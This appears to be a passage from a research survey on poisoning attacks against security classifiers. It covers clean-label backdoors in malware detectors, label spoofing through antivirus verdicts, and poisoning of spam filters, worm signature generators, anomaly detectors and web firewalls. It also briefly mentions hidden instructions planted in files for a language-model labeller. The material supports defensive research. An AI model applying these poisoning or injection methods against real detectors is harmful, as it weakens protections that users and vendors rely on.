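The protection disappeared when the attacker chose harmless programs that resemble malware. Wang and colleagues had argued in 2025 that such programs make better carriers, as the weight calculation above would suggest. With them, the same pattern succeeded 99% of the time on both datasets. A standard outlier filter then removed nearly all the planted files, but it did much worse against patterns whose values occur together in real goodware. One of these patterns succeeded 79% of the time on the older data and 99% on the newer, while the filter removed only 1% and 10% of the planted files, respectively. The 79% is an average of three runs that varied widely. Utomo and colleagues changed only feature values, not the programs themselves, so their results don't show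 how many real files could carry these patterns.

*RAMP* did alter program files, and it tested two neural networks that read a file's raw bytes instead of a list of features. The researchers updated trained networks with 32,000 files, of which 320 were planted. A random trigger in ordinary harmless programs had an average success rate of only 5% on one network and 10% on the other. Even when 10% of the files were planted, the success rate reached only about 30%.

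They then altered the harmless programs to look malicious to the detector before adding the trigger, which raised the programs' average score to about 0.85. Success at a 1% poisoning rate rose to between 65% and 73% on the first network, averaged over five runs, but only to about 14% on the second. A trigger design from earlier research worked better on the second network, succeeding 65% of the time in ordinary programs and 99% in the altered ones.

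A program altered to look malicious might also be labelled malicious, which would defeat the attacker's purpose. The researchers checked 200 of their altered programs on VirusTotal, and only 1% drew enough detections to count as malware under EMBER2024's five-engine rule. When they used content from real malware for the alterations, 97% did. Independent labelling therefore limits what an attacker can plant, but a program can look malicious to one detector and harmless to almost all the others. This attacker also needed to see the detector's scores before the update, and a vendor can make those scores harder to obtain.

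These tests confirm that correct labels do not rule out a backdoor. The effect of a 1% poisoning rate also looks far less predictable than it did from the 2.8% figure, because success ranged from under 2% to over 99% depending on the detector, the trigger and the choice of harmless programs.

### Backdoors for one family or one file

The backdoor in the 2020 experiments works for any malware that carries the trigger. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, start from the observation that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own. They designed a backdoor that opens only when the trigger meets traits that one malware family (a group of related malicious programs) already shares. If *t* is the trigger, the attacker wants:

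- *f*(*x* + *t*) = 0 for malware from the attacker's own family
- *f*(*x* + *t*) = 1 for all other malware
- *f*(*x* + *t*) = 0 for harmless programs

The planted files are still harmless apps with correct labels. The trigger only has to add the evidence of harmlessness that the chosen malware family lacks, and the classifier should continue to flag other malware with the same trigger.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a neural network trained on Android apps from 2015 and 2016. They poisoned 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps, and tried ten malware families in turn. Between 74% and 98% of the chosen family's samples with the trigger got past the detector, as did 9% to 66% of other malware with the trigger. The 66% occurred when the chosen family shared many traits with other malware, which made it hard to single out. The detector's F1 score on ordinary apps stayed within 0.003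 of the clean model's 0.926.

The attack also worked under two realistic constraints. When the researchers had to build the trigger from pieces of real app code, the success rate for three families was between 79% and 93%. When they let the defender train on two thirds of the family's samples with correct labels, at least 88% of triggered samples still passed. However, they split their apps at random rather than by date, so the results do not show how long such a backdoor would protect new versions of the malware.

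A narrow backdoor is harder to discover because fewer inputs reveal it. A defender who guessed the trigger and tried it on assorted malware might find that the detector still flagged most of it. Yang and colleagues used a scanner trained on thousands of models to distinguish clean ones from deliberately poisoned ones. Its AUC, which would be 0.5 for random guessing, was 0.919 against the stealthiest 2020 attack and 0.960 against an ordinary backdoor in the Android detector, but at most 0.557 against Jigsaw Puzzle.

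Part of the gap may come from the poisoning rate, which was 4% for the 2020 attack and 0.1% to 0.2% for Jigsaw Puzzle. A defender could scan for one malware family at a time, but Yang and colleagues expect attackers to respond by splitting their malware into smaller groups, each with its own trigger.

Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) targeted a single malicious file in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, but their first experiment poisoned EMBER detectors against whole malware families, without a trigger. Planted samples making up 1% of the training data cut LightGBM's detection of the chosen family from 95% to 47% on average, but also lowered overall accuracy from 98% to 95%. The researchers could easily detect such attacks by keeping 20 samples of each family and retesting them after every training round. Looking for a drop in detection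 of more than 20 percentage points caught about 99% of the attacks.

To hide a single file, they added the same inert content to the chosen malware and to the harmless programs that most resembled it. They tried this on 100 files from each of 234 families. To stop the detector from catching the chosen file at all, they needed on average 8.7% of the training data for LightGBM and 7.5% for a neural network. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The family check caught almost none of these attacks, because the rest of the family remained detectable. When they lowered its threshold to five points, it caught 73% of attacks on LightGBM but raised a false alarm in 70% of clean cases.

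The gain in concealment therefore required many files. The attack used 8.7% of EMBER's training set, which is more than 50,000 programs, and Shapira and colleagues expected an attack on a real feed to need a few million. The attack may also be less specific than its name implies. They showed that other malware without the trigger was still detected, but not whether other malware with the trigger would also evade detection. If it would, this is a backdoor like the one in the 2020 experiments, and the family check failed because its samples did not contain the trigger.

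### Backdoors in network-traffic detectors

A program file is one training example, and its author controls all of it. A detector of malicious network traffic, by contrast, usually learns from summaries of many connections, such as the number of bytes a computer exchanged in 30 seconds. An attacker can add connections but can't remove other people's, and one added connection changes several totals at once. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) notes that these dependencies make it particularly difficult to produce real traffic whose features contain the trigger.

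*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers can poison a network traffic classifier using correctly labelled samples. The main test used recorded traffic from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) inside a university. Against a detector built from decision trees, the attack success rate reached 70% with 0.1% of the training data poisoned and 95% with 1%. A neural network was generally more resistant. The attack also worked on a second botnet dataset and on classifiers that distinguish video traffic from chat or file transfers.

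The poisoning changed the detectors' F1 scores on ordinary traffic by up to 0.037 on average. This is a larger change than the malware backdoors caused, and it might attract attention. Attribution scores mattered less than the 2020 experiments suggested. Simpler measures of feature importance, which the attacker could compute from a small dataset without querying the detector, worked at least as well as SHAP on average.

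The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of features. When another neural network first compressed each block of 100 connections into its own features, a 1% poisoning rate gave a success rate of only 6.6%, and a 10% poisoning rate gave 63%. This shows that results for one way of summarising traffic may not carry over to another, though compressing the traffic this way is not a reliable defence.

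"Correctly labelled" also applies more loosely here than it does to programs. In the basic version of the attack, the trigger is a series of connections copied from the botnet's traffic and repeated among benign connections. The attacker does not change the labels, but an analyst who saw those connections might not consider the traffic benign.

Other recent work on intrusion detectors assumes a stronger attacker, who can also change labels. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) describes backdoor attacks as pairing a trigger with a changed label. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), the attacker also inserts the trigger and flips the label, for example by uploading a poisoned dataset that the victim downloads. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports backdoors that required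 poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data. That is a hundredth of the smallest share in the 2023 experiments, but the two figures are comparable only if the attackers had the same control over the labels.

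## When the labels can be manipulated

In label spoofing, unlike clean-label poisoning, an attacker alters a file so that an outside labeller gives it the wrong label, and the builder then trains on both. For most malware detectors, the labeller is a group of antivirus engines, so the attack depends on how the engines reach their verdicts and how builders combine those verdicts.

### From verdicts to labels

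VirusTotal reports what each engine decided about a file but gives no overall verdict, as *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, points out. The builder has to produce one. If *v<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) is 1 when engine *j* flags file *x* and 0 when it does not, the usual rule is:

*y*(*x*) = 1 if Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *v<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) ≥ *t*, and 0 otherwise

The threshold *t* is the number of engines that must agree before a file counts as malicious. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 research papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained how they handled the verdicts, 82 used a threshold, and 50 set it at one, so a single engine's mistake could cause a harmless program to be labeled malware. EMBER's threshold of more than 40 engines was unusually strict. The formula omits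 EMBER's step of discarding files that fell between its benign and malicious cutoffs.

Other people then rely on the result. An antivirus company writes a signature, its engine applies the signature, VirusTotal publishes the verdict, a dataset builder counts it when labeling the file, and researchers train detectors on the dataset. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces several well-known detectors back to engine verdicts. Someone who downloads a finished dataset may know only that a file's label is 1, not whether 6 or 60 engines flagged it.

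### How steady and independent the verdicts are

These labels can change even without an attacker. Zhu and colleagues had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 Windows programs every day for more than a year and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines. The programs had all been first submitted on one day in August 2018, and about half had been flagged by at least one engine. The engines changed their verdicts 2.57 million times. About two thirds of these changes were part of short glitches, in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day. In 15% of cases, an engine gave a different verdict although neither its version nor its update date had changed.

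A threshold removes much of this noise. With *t* = 1, 42% of the programs had each label at some point during the year, but with *t* = 2 only 3% did. The share stayed below 10% for thresholds from 2 to 31 and rose to 30% at 40. EMBER's rule falls in this unstable range, although a program that drops to 40 detections or fewer leaves the dataset rather than becoming "benign".

The label on old malware rarely changes from malicious to benign. *LAMDA* (2025), a dataset for studying how Android malware changes over time, includes 44,383 apps from 2013 that were labelled malicious, and only 24 of them now count as benign. Labels are less stable for newer files, which are the ones a vendor most needs when it retrains a detector. *Maat* (2020) tracked several labelling rules on hand-checked Android apps for four months and found that the rules' accuracy fluctuated, especially on recently developed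 apps.

A steady label can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues produced 80 new files by obfuscating two harmless programs, which means scrambling their code to make it hard to read. Companies obfuscate software to protect it from copying, and malware authors do it to hide. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the 80 files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines raised almost no false alarms on 156 harmless programs without obfuscation. Two original programs are a small sample, but the result suggests that many engines treat obfuscation itself as evidence of malware.

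The engines' verdicts are also not independent. Zhu and colleagues found five groups, with 16 engines in all, whose verdicts were closely correlated. In the largest group, pairs of engines had nearly identical verdict histories on 98% of the programs. At a threshold of five, the six engines in that group could determine a label without any other engine.

EMBER2024's rule about unrelated engines deals with this problem when the tie is public, such as when one company owns both brands. But one of the groups contained engines from Microsoft, McAfee and Cyren, which were different companies, so a rule based on known ties might count their votes separately.

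### Why an attacker need not control the engines

The first experiments with backdoors in malware detectors assumed that attackers could not change the labels. In a 2021 paper, Severi and colleagues wrote that labels from several independent engines "would be impossible for an attacker to control".

In one sense they were right, because the later attacks did not break into any engine or change its signatures. But a label depends on the file, which the attacker writes, so an attacker who can predict how the engines will react to a change can choose the label without controlling the engines.

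To poison a detector, the attacker also needs the change to make little difference to the detector's own view of the file. If φ(*x*) is the feature vector that the detector computes, the attacker looks for an altered file *x′* with:

*y*(*x′*) ≠ *y*(*x*), while φ(*x′*) ≈ φ(*x*)

If altering a file hardly changes its features, the detector trains on almost the same numbers as before, but with the opposite label. As the weight calculation for clean-label backdoors showed, a wrong label of this kind affects training much more than a correct one. If the features changed a great deal, the detector would learn something about the altered file but little about the original.

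Both conditions can hold at once because engines and learned detectors examine files differently. Engines still rely heavily on signatures, which may match a short run of bytes or the hash of one component, while a learned detector usually summarises the whole file. Changing a few bytes can therefore create or destroy a signature match but hardly affect a summary such as a table of byte frequencies. Joyce and colleagues note that engines also use learned models and general rules of thumb, so the mismatch is only partial.

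### Harmless apps that look infected

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues introduced the term "label spoofing" and an attack called AndroVenom in *Trust Under Siege* (2025). They added a small piece of known malware to harmless Android apps without changing what the apps did. Three widely used feature extractors ignored the part of each app that held the malware, so the feature vectors stayed the same.

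They uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, and on average 13 of 62 engines flagged each one. As a control, they unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 harmless apps without adding anything. No engine flagged any of these, so the added piece caused the detections. An app with 13 detections would count as malicious under most of the rules in the survey, and under EMBER2024's rule if at least five of the engines were unrelated. EMBER's rule would discard it.

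The engines also tended to name the malware family the piece came from, so an attacker could choose the family label too. After the test, VirusTotal deleted the 160 apps at Lan and colleagues' request.

They simulated the rest of the attack to avoid contaminating other people's data. They took about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, used 80% for training, and labeled some of the harmless training apps "malicious". They tested three sets of features. Drebin records permissions, function calls and network addresses, MaMaDroid records the order of function calls, and MalScan records the network of functions that call one another. The table gives the share of malware each detector caught with its threshold set to allow a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over ten runs.

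| Features and model | No poisoning | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear classifier | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Lan and colleagues summarise the effect of 1% poisoning as a 15% loss of performance at low false positive rates. Their detailed results show smaller losses, ranging from about 1 to 12 percentage points, and repeated runs of the same detector often differed by more than these losses. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector lost more than 2 points. Poisoning 10% of the data does much clearer damage, but an attacker would need thousands of apps even in this modest training set, and a vendor would probably notice the decline.

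The targeted attack needed far fewer files. The researchers added five near-copies of TikTok's feature vector to the training data, each labelled as malware. These made up 0.015% of the training set. At a false positive rate of 1%, four of the five detectors then flagged the genuine TikTok app in all ten runs, and the neural network did so in eight. Detection of actual malware hardly changed.

The stricter threshold gave some protection, because a harmless app has to reach a higher score before the detector flags it. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, five copies still worked in eight or nine of ten runs against the MalScan and MaMaDroid detectors and in six against the neural network, but never against the boosted trees or the linear classifier. With 500 copies, the attack worked in every run against the boosted trees, while even 1,000 copies failed against the linear classifier. Vendors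 have good reason to choose strict thresholds, so the results at 0.1% are probably the better guide to a commercial product, though they cover only one app.

Unlike a malware author, who wants a missed detection, this attacker wants a false alarm on someone else's program. A competitor might gain from such an alarm, and Lan and colleagues also imagine a government using one to suppress legitimate software. A vendor could protect a famous app by exempting programs that carry its developer's digital signature, but a small developer is less likely to get such an exemption.

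### Spoofing in both directions

AndroVenom works only if the detector's features don't cover the part of the app that the attacker changed. Lan and colleagues recommend extending the features to cover that part. The detector could then associate the "malicious" label with the added piece without flagging the original app.

Yang, Wang and colleagues removed this dependence with an attack called Bi-Iocane. They changed far less than 1% of each Windows program, at points that mattered to the engines' signatures. Some changes made malware look clean, and others made harmless programs look infected. The attacker needs to see the engines' verdicts but doesn't need to know anything about the detector that is trained later.

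The researchers ran 13 commercial and free engines on their own computers. Targeting one engine at a time, they changed a "malicious" verdict to "benign" in 91% of attempts on average. The lowest rate was 83%, against Microsoft Defender. Changing "benign" to "malicious" worked on ten of the engines, with an average success rate of 86% on those ten.

They then tested whether the false labels would spread to learned detectors. Their dataset had 241,070 Windows files, roughly half of them malicious, and a file counted as benign only if all 13 engines passed it. They trained eight detectors, which between them used byte statistics, raw bytes, file structure, program instructions, graphs of the program and images made from its bytes. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 benign programs that every detector had classified correctly before the attack. For each target, the researchers added up to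 100 slightly different spoofed copies to the training set and retrained the detectors.

With 100 copies per target, the detectors misclassified the unaltered targets 92.08% of the time on average (96.7% for malware and 87.5% for harmless programs). With five copies per target, the average was 56%. The detectors' F1 score on ordinary files stayed within 0.15 percentage points of its clean value of 97.43%.

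When the labels came from Microsoft Defender alone, the attack success rate with 100 copies was 97.9%, so requiring 13 engines to agree lowered it by only about six points.

Yang, Wang and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 0.06% per target, which counts only the 100 or so copies aimed at one program. All 60 targets shared one training set, so the attacker contributed 3.7% of the data in total, and the 92% result comes from that higher rate. An attacker with a single target might still need only 0.06%. The researchers tested this on two programs, the WannaCry ransomware and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus product. When the training set contained 100 copies of just one of them, all eight detectors misjudged that program. However, two hand-picked programs are too few to show how often this would work on others.

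VirusTotal was a harder test because it has more than 70 engines and the researchers had tuned their changes to only 13. When they submitted 30 altered harmless programs, the average number of detections rose from 0 to 25.9, enough for a "malicious" label under most rules, though not under EMBER's. For 30 altered malicious programs, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4. Almost any rule would still label a program with 29 detections as malware, and the best an attacker could hope for is that EMBER's would discard it. The experiment therefore showed that an attacker can make harmless software look malicious on VirusTotal, but it did not show that an attacker can make well-known malware look harmless there.

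Yang, Wang and colleagues estimate that changes tuned to all 70 or so engines would alter less than 0.1% of a file, and they suggest that complete evasion may be feasible. The estimate covers only the size of the changes, and it assumes that the attacker could find working changes for every engine and that those changes would not interfere with one another.

EMBER2024's counting rule helps explain the difference between the two directions. A harmless file is labelled malicious if at least five unrelated engines flag it, whereas malware is labelled benign only if no engine does. For malware that 52 engines already recognise, the attacker has to change all 52 verdicts.

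An attacker who wants malware labeled benign may do better to use new malware than to disguise old malware, because there may be no malicious verdicts to change. EMBER2024, for example, includes 6,315 malicious files that no engine flagged at first.

Both studies assume, without testing it, that the builder collects the spoofed files and trains on them. But Joyce and colleagues, for example, randomly selected a fixed number of files for each week and file type, so they would have left out many of an attacker's submissions. A vendor that trains on everything in its feed would not have this protection.

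### Remedies and their costs

One answer is to require more engines to flag a file before labeling it malicious. Requiring more than 40 would have kept the typical spoofed file from either attack out of the malicious class. But *MH-1M* reports that although requiring more engines makes the labels more trustworthy, it also misses much more of the malware. *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware confirmed by experts' technical reports, contains some samples that no engine detected. A detector trained on labels from a very strict rule learns mainly from malware that existing products already catch.

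Builders can also give the engines different weights, which changes the rule to Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) ≥ *t*. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving less weight to engines that always vote together, which they call "redundant votes". If six such engines each had a weight of one sixth, together they would count as one engine. How much this would have reduced AndroVenom's 13 detections depends on which engines made them.

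The weights also need regular checking. When Zhu and colleagues repeated their measurements on Android apps, one engine was no longer in the largest group, and some engines that had followed others on Windows programs now led them.

Relying on a few engines with good reputations can still produce wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues examined nine engines that earlier papers had trusted. Several of these engines flagged most of the obfuscated harmless programs, and a rule requiring all nine to agree missed about half of the test malware. A short list also gives an attacker fewer engines to fool.

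Waiting for the verdicts to settle helps with some errors. Zhu and colleagues suggest scanning a file on three consecutive days, which exposes the one-day glitches with little effort. They found little benefit in following the labels for months. Joyce and colleagues' 30-day wait is instead meant to give the engines time to recognise new malware.

Waiting probably helps much less when a harmless program contains a piece of malware. The engines have detected the piece correctly, so there is no obvious reason for their verdict to change.

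Waiting makes the training set older. At Kaspersky's rate of 500,000 new malicious files a day, a 30-day delay holds back about 15 million files. Rescanning also takes work, because VirusTotal does not repeat scans on its own and, as *Maat* notes, limits daily requests under academic licences.

A builder can instead run a file in a sandbox and observe what it does. One of AndroVenom's apps should behave like the harmless app it is, which would contradict the engines' labels. Running every file would take a lot of computing, so Yang, Wang and colleagues propose extra checks when the engines disagree on a file, its detection count is near the threshold or its label changes abruptly. The spoofed harmless files in both studies, with about 13 and 26 detections, would have qualified for these checks.

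Sandbox results are less reliable for disguised malware. A planted file only has to be read during training, so the attacker doesn't need it to run. Malware broken by the alteration would do nothing harmful in a sandbox and might seem to deserve its "benign" label. To keep it out, the builder would have to reject files that fail to run, including some legitimate ones. Working malware can also go unnoticed, as a few unaltered samples did in Severi and colleagues' sandbox test.

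Another remedy is to limit near-identical files, since both targeted attacks rely on many copies of one program. Joyce and colleagues already discard a file that closely resembles one they have chosen from the same week. This might have removed most of Bi-Iocane's copies if they had arrived in the same week, but Joyce and colleagues do not compare files from different weeks. Legitimate software also appears in many similar versions, so removing too many of them would lose examples of harmless updates.

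Filters that look for suspicious training files did not solve the problem. Yang, Wang and colleagues tried six defences, and the attack success rate under the 13-engine rule fell only from 92% to between 82% and 87%. Five of the six removed the 5% of files in each class that they ranked most suspicious, enough to remove every planted file if the ranking had been correct.

Lan and colleagues tested a filter that compares each file's label with those of its nearest neighbours. The spoofed copies of TikTok were one another's neighbours and all had the same false label, so they often passed the filter. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter stopped the attack on the MalScan detector, but it also reduced the share of malware that MalScan caught when there was no attack from 67% to 19%.

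Human experts can check both the engines and the sandbox by examining a file's code and judging what it is for. Severi and colleagues describe screening a feed as "remarkably onerous" because of the number of files and the specialised staff and tools it requires. Expert review is more practical for disputed files, or for a small test set that the builder can trust independently of the feed. Such a test set would reveal a general decline in accuracy, but not a false alarm on an app it didn't include.

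Language models might reduce the effort that some of this review takes, but there is little evidence on how reliably they label. *MASCOT* (2025), a dataset of malware source code, used one to help with compiling and labelling. The paper assumes that the model will at worst leave a label missing, rather than give a wrong one, and does not measure how often it is wrong. That assumption would be risky for files from a public feed, because attackers can put text in them for the model to read, like the hidden instructions in Apurba and colleagues' tests.

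## Detectors that learn from the traffic they guard

Many spam filters, network monitors and web firewalls take their training data from the traffic they protect. An attacker may be able to poison that data by sending the victim an email or a web request, without using a public threat feed. These detectors also have to be retrained often. Spammers change their wording, companies install new software and networks grow, so a detector trained on old traffic raises false alarms and misses new attacks. Each retraining gives the attacker another chance to influence the detector.

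The loop has the same steps each time. The detector observes traffic, the operator's system decides what to learn from and with which label, training produces an update, and the update goes into service. Some labels come from users who report a message as spam or rescue one from the spam folder. Others come from the current detector, in which case the next training set is:

*A*<sup>(t)</sup> = all *x* in *T*<sup>(t)</sup> with *f*<sup>(t)</sup>(*x*) = 0

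Let *T*<sup>(t)</sup> be the traffic in round *t*, and let *f*<sup>(t)</sup> be the current detector, which returns 0 for traffic it considers normal. The operator trains the next detector, *f*<sup>(t+1)</sup>, on *A*<sup>(t)</sup>, the part of *T*<sup>(t)</sup> for which *f*<sup>(t)</sup> returns 0. This keeps out crude poisoning, which the detector flags, but any attack traffic it misses becomes an example of normal traffic. An attacker who gets even a little traffic past the detector in one round can therefore find it easier to evade detection in the next.

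### A spam filter that learned to block ordinary mail

User labels don't have this circularity, but an attacker can exploit even correct ones. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for example every week, on everyone's mail. The attacker can write any message text, but all the attacker's messages enter the training set labelled as spam. Those labels are correct, so careful labelling by hand would not help. The attacker aims to make the filter block legitimate mail until the victim stops using it.

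SpamBayes gives each word *w* a score between 0 and 1, where 1 points to spam:

*P*(*w*) = *N<sub>H</sub>N<sub>S</sub>*(*w*) / (*N<sub>H</sub>N<sub>S</sub>*(*w*) + *N<sub>S</sub>N<sub>H</sub>*(*w*))

*N<sub>S</sub>* and *N<sub>H</sub>* are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and *N<sub>S</sub>*(*w*) and *N<sub>H</sub>*(*w*) are the numbers of each that contain the word. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a default value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most indicative words into a score for the message. With the default settings, it labels a message spam if the score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is 0.15 or less, and "unsure" otherwise.

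Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word occurs in 50 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam. Its spam score is 0.09. The attacker now sends 101 messages that each contain a whole dictionary. The word then occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.68. A common word found in 1,000 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages hardly changes, from 0.33 to 0.37. The damage comes mostly from less common words, because the filter has seen few legitimate messages that contain them.

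Nelson and colleagues tested this on a public collection of real mail. After training on 10,000 ordinary messages and 101 attack messages (1% of the training set), the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a set of online discussion groups, which worked better than a standard dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. The attack messages were few but long. When they made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail, so a simple length check might have caught them.

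An attacker can also block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contains words that message is likely to contain. An attacker who added 100 messages to an original inbox of 5,000 and guessed half the target message's words caused the filter to misclassify it 32% of the time. In a larger attack, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. The researchers tried only 20 target messages.

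They also tested a defence that trains small filters with and without each new message and rejects the message if it reduces accuracy too much. On a test set of 50 messages, each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cutoff separated the two perfectly. The defence failed against the attack on a single message because the test set did not contain the future message that the attacker wanted to block. Another defence, which reset the filter's thresholds after each training round, kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder but moved almost all spam to "unsure".

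*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reproduces several real emails that look much like these attack messages, with many rare words and no sales pitch. The resemblance does not show that the senders of these emails meant to poison a filter.

### Misleading automatic signature writers

Some systems take people out of the labelling step altogether. In the early 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) spread faster than analysts could write signatures for them, so researchers built systems that collected suspicious network connections and derived signatures automatically. One system, Polygraph, was designed for worms that rewrite most of their code with every copy. It searched for the few bytes that such a worm cannot change without breaking its attack.

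*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) simulates a worm that sends a harmless decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy resembles that copy but lacks the essential bytes. Since both come from the same infected computer, the system collects both as suspicious. Polygraph groups connections that share distinctive content, and each decoy shares more with its own copy of the worm than the copies share with one another. Polygraph may therefore pair each copy with its decoy and derive a signature from their shared content, and that signature doesn't match other copies.

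Polygraph produced three types of signature, and its makers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the collected connections were irrelevant. Perdisci and colleagues tested their own version of Polygraph, because the original was not public. In two sets of tests with one decoy per copy of the worm, so that half the connections were noise, all three types failed together in 44% and 20% of runs. With two decoys per copy, they failed together in 62% and 85%. The paper's claim that 50% noise defeats the system in a majority of cases is therefore too strong for all three types together. The tests still show that resistance to accidental noise is weak evidence of resistance to deliberate noise.

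An attacker can also make such a system block legitimate traffic. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, another system that generates signatures. The attacker's computer first scans the network so that Autograph classifies it as infected. It then sends requests that resemble ordinary visits to a particular service, and Autograph learns a rule that also blocks real visitors.

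### Poisoning a baseline week by week

An anomaly detector learns a baseline of normal activity, without any examples of attacks, and flags departures from it. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a detector that monitors traffic volumes across a large network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the measurements. It subtracts these patterns from each new measurement and raises an alarm if too much is left over.

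In the week before flooding a victim with traffic along one route through the network, the attacker sends extra, irregular traffic along the same route. The detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal, so less of the later flood registers as abnormal. On data from Abilene, an American research network, the detector missed 4% of simulated floods when it was unpoisoned and 24% after the attacker increased traffic on the poisoned links by an average of 10%.

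A patient attacker can start with less poison and add a little more each week. The operator retrains the detector weekly and removes any anomalies it has found, but the poison it missed stays in the data. Rubinstein and colleagues report that raising the volume of poison by 5% a week for three weeks gave a 50% chance of evading the detector. Nelson compared weekly growth rates between 1% and 15%. Faster growth did serious damage within a few weeks, whereas slower growth took many weeks but was harder to notice.

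Limiting how much each update can change the detector does not stop this. Suppose a monitor learns how much data a computer normally uploads in a day and raises an alarm at anything above 150% of that baseline. The baseline starts at 100 megabytes, and an attacker who controls the computer wants to steal 300 megabytes in one day. Every week the operator resets the baseline to the past week's daily average, but rejects any update that changes it by more than 10%.

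The attacker keeps uploads exactly 10% above the current baseline, so no day triggers the alarm and every update passes the limit. After *n* updates, the baseline is 100 × 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> megabytes. After eight updates, it is 214 megabytes and the alarm level is 322, high enough for the theft to go unnoticed. Tightening the limit to 2% would only delay the theft until 36 updates had passed.

The operator could instead compare each new baseline with the original one and reject any that differs by more than 30%. The alarm level could then never exceed 195 megabytes. But if legitimate uploads grew by 2% a week, this rule would start rejecting valid updates in the fourteenth week.

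Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) ran into the same difficulty in *ANTIDOTE*. They tested the gradual attack on simulated weeks of steady traffic, because the real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the detector did not work consistently from week to week even without an attacker. They explain that the detector cannot distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. The results therefore show how the gradual attack works when conditions favour the detector, but not how often it would succeed on a real network.

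The 2009 paper's defence is a version of PCA that measures variation with medians instead of squared deviations from the mean. Changing the 5 in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 100 raises the mean from 3 to 22 but leaves the median at 3. An attacker's extreme values therefore have much less effect on the model. The new detector performed about as well as the old one on clean traffic and much better on poisoned traffic. A median would not help in the upload example, where the attacker raises every day's total slightly and no value is extreme.

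Other anomaly detectors may be harder to poison. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied detectors for industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and machinery. These detectors use a neural network that learns to reproduce normal measurements, and they flag a possible attack when it reproduces new ones poorly. An attacker could poison them as they retrained, but they appeared more robust than detectors in other fields.

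### Learning a firewall's rules from live requests

A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website. Most block requests that match the signatures of known attacks. *WAPP* (2026) describes a system that instead learns what people normally enter in each field of a site and blocks everything else. This can stop attacks that no signature covers, but the live requests it learns from may include attacks that the existing firewall missed.

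The researchers first let it learn from all requests without a filter. They used about 1,000 requests to the username field of a practice website and then tried ten attacks:

| Share of malicious requests in the training data | Attacks the learned rule let through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 50% |
| 1% or more | 100% |

At this scale, 0.2% is two requests. Two are enough because the unfiltered learner has no minimum frequency for a character, so a single request can widen the range of characters the rule accepts. The rule blocked none of the 15 legitimate usernames in the test, so a check for false alarms would not have revealed a problem. Even without poisoning, the rule for a comment field let through 30% of attacks, because ordinary comments contain much of the punctuation used in attacks.

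The researchers then added a filter that uses seven signs of trustworthiness. For example, it ignores requests that the existing firewall flagged or that the website answered with an error, and it writes no rule for a page until at least 50 different addresses have contacted that page. It allows a special character in a field only if at least 90% of the values entered there contain it. Several commercial firewalls already require a minimum number of requests or sources before they trust a learned rule.

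On a separate dataset in which about 10% of the training requests were malicious, the filter reduced the share of attacks that got through from 35% to 9%. The share of rules that let through at least one attack fell from 73% to 11%. *WAPP* combines the two measures in a resilience score, which rose from 53% to 90%. An older method of profiling web requests scored 62%. The filter missed 40 of the 116 malicious training requests, so much of the gain came from limiting how those requests affected what the system learned. The 90% rule for characters contributed most.

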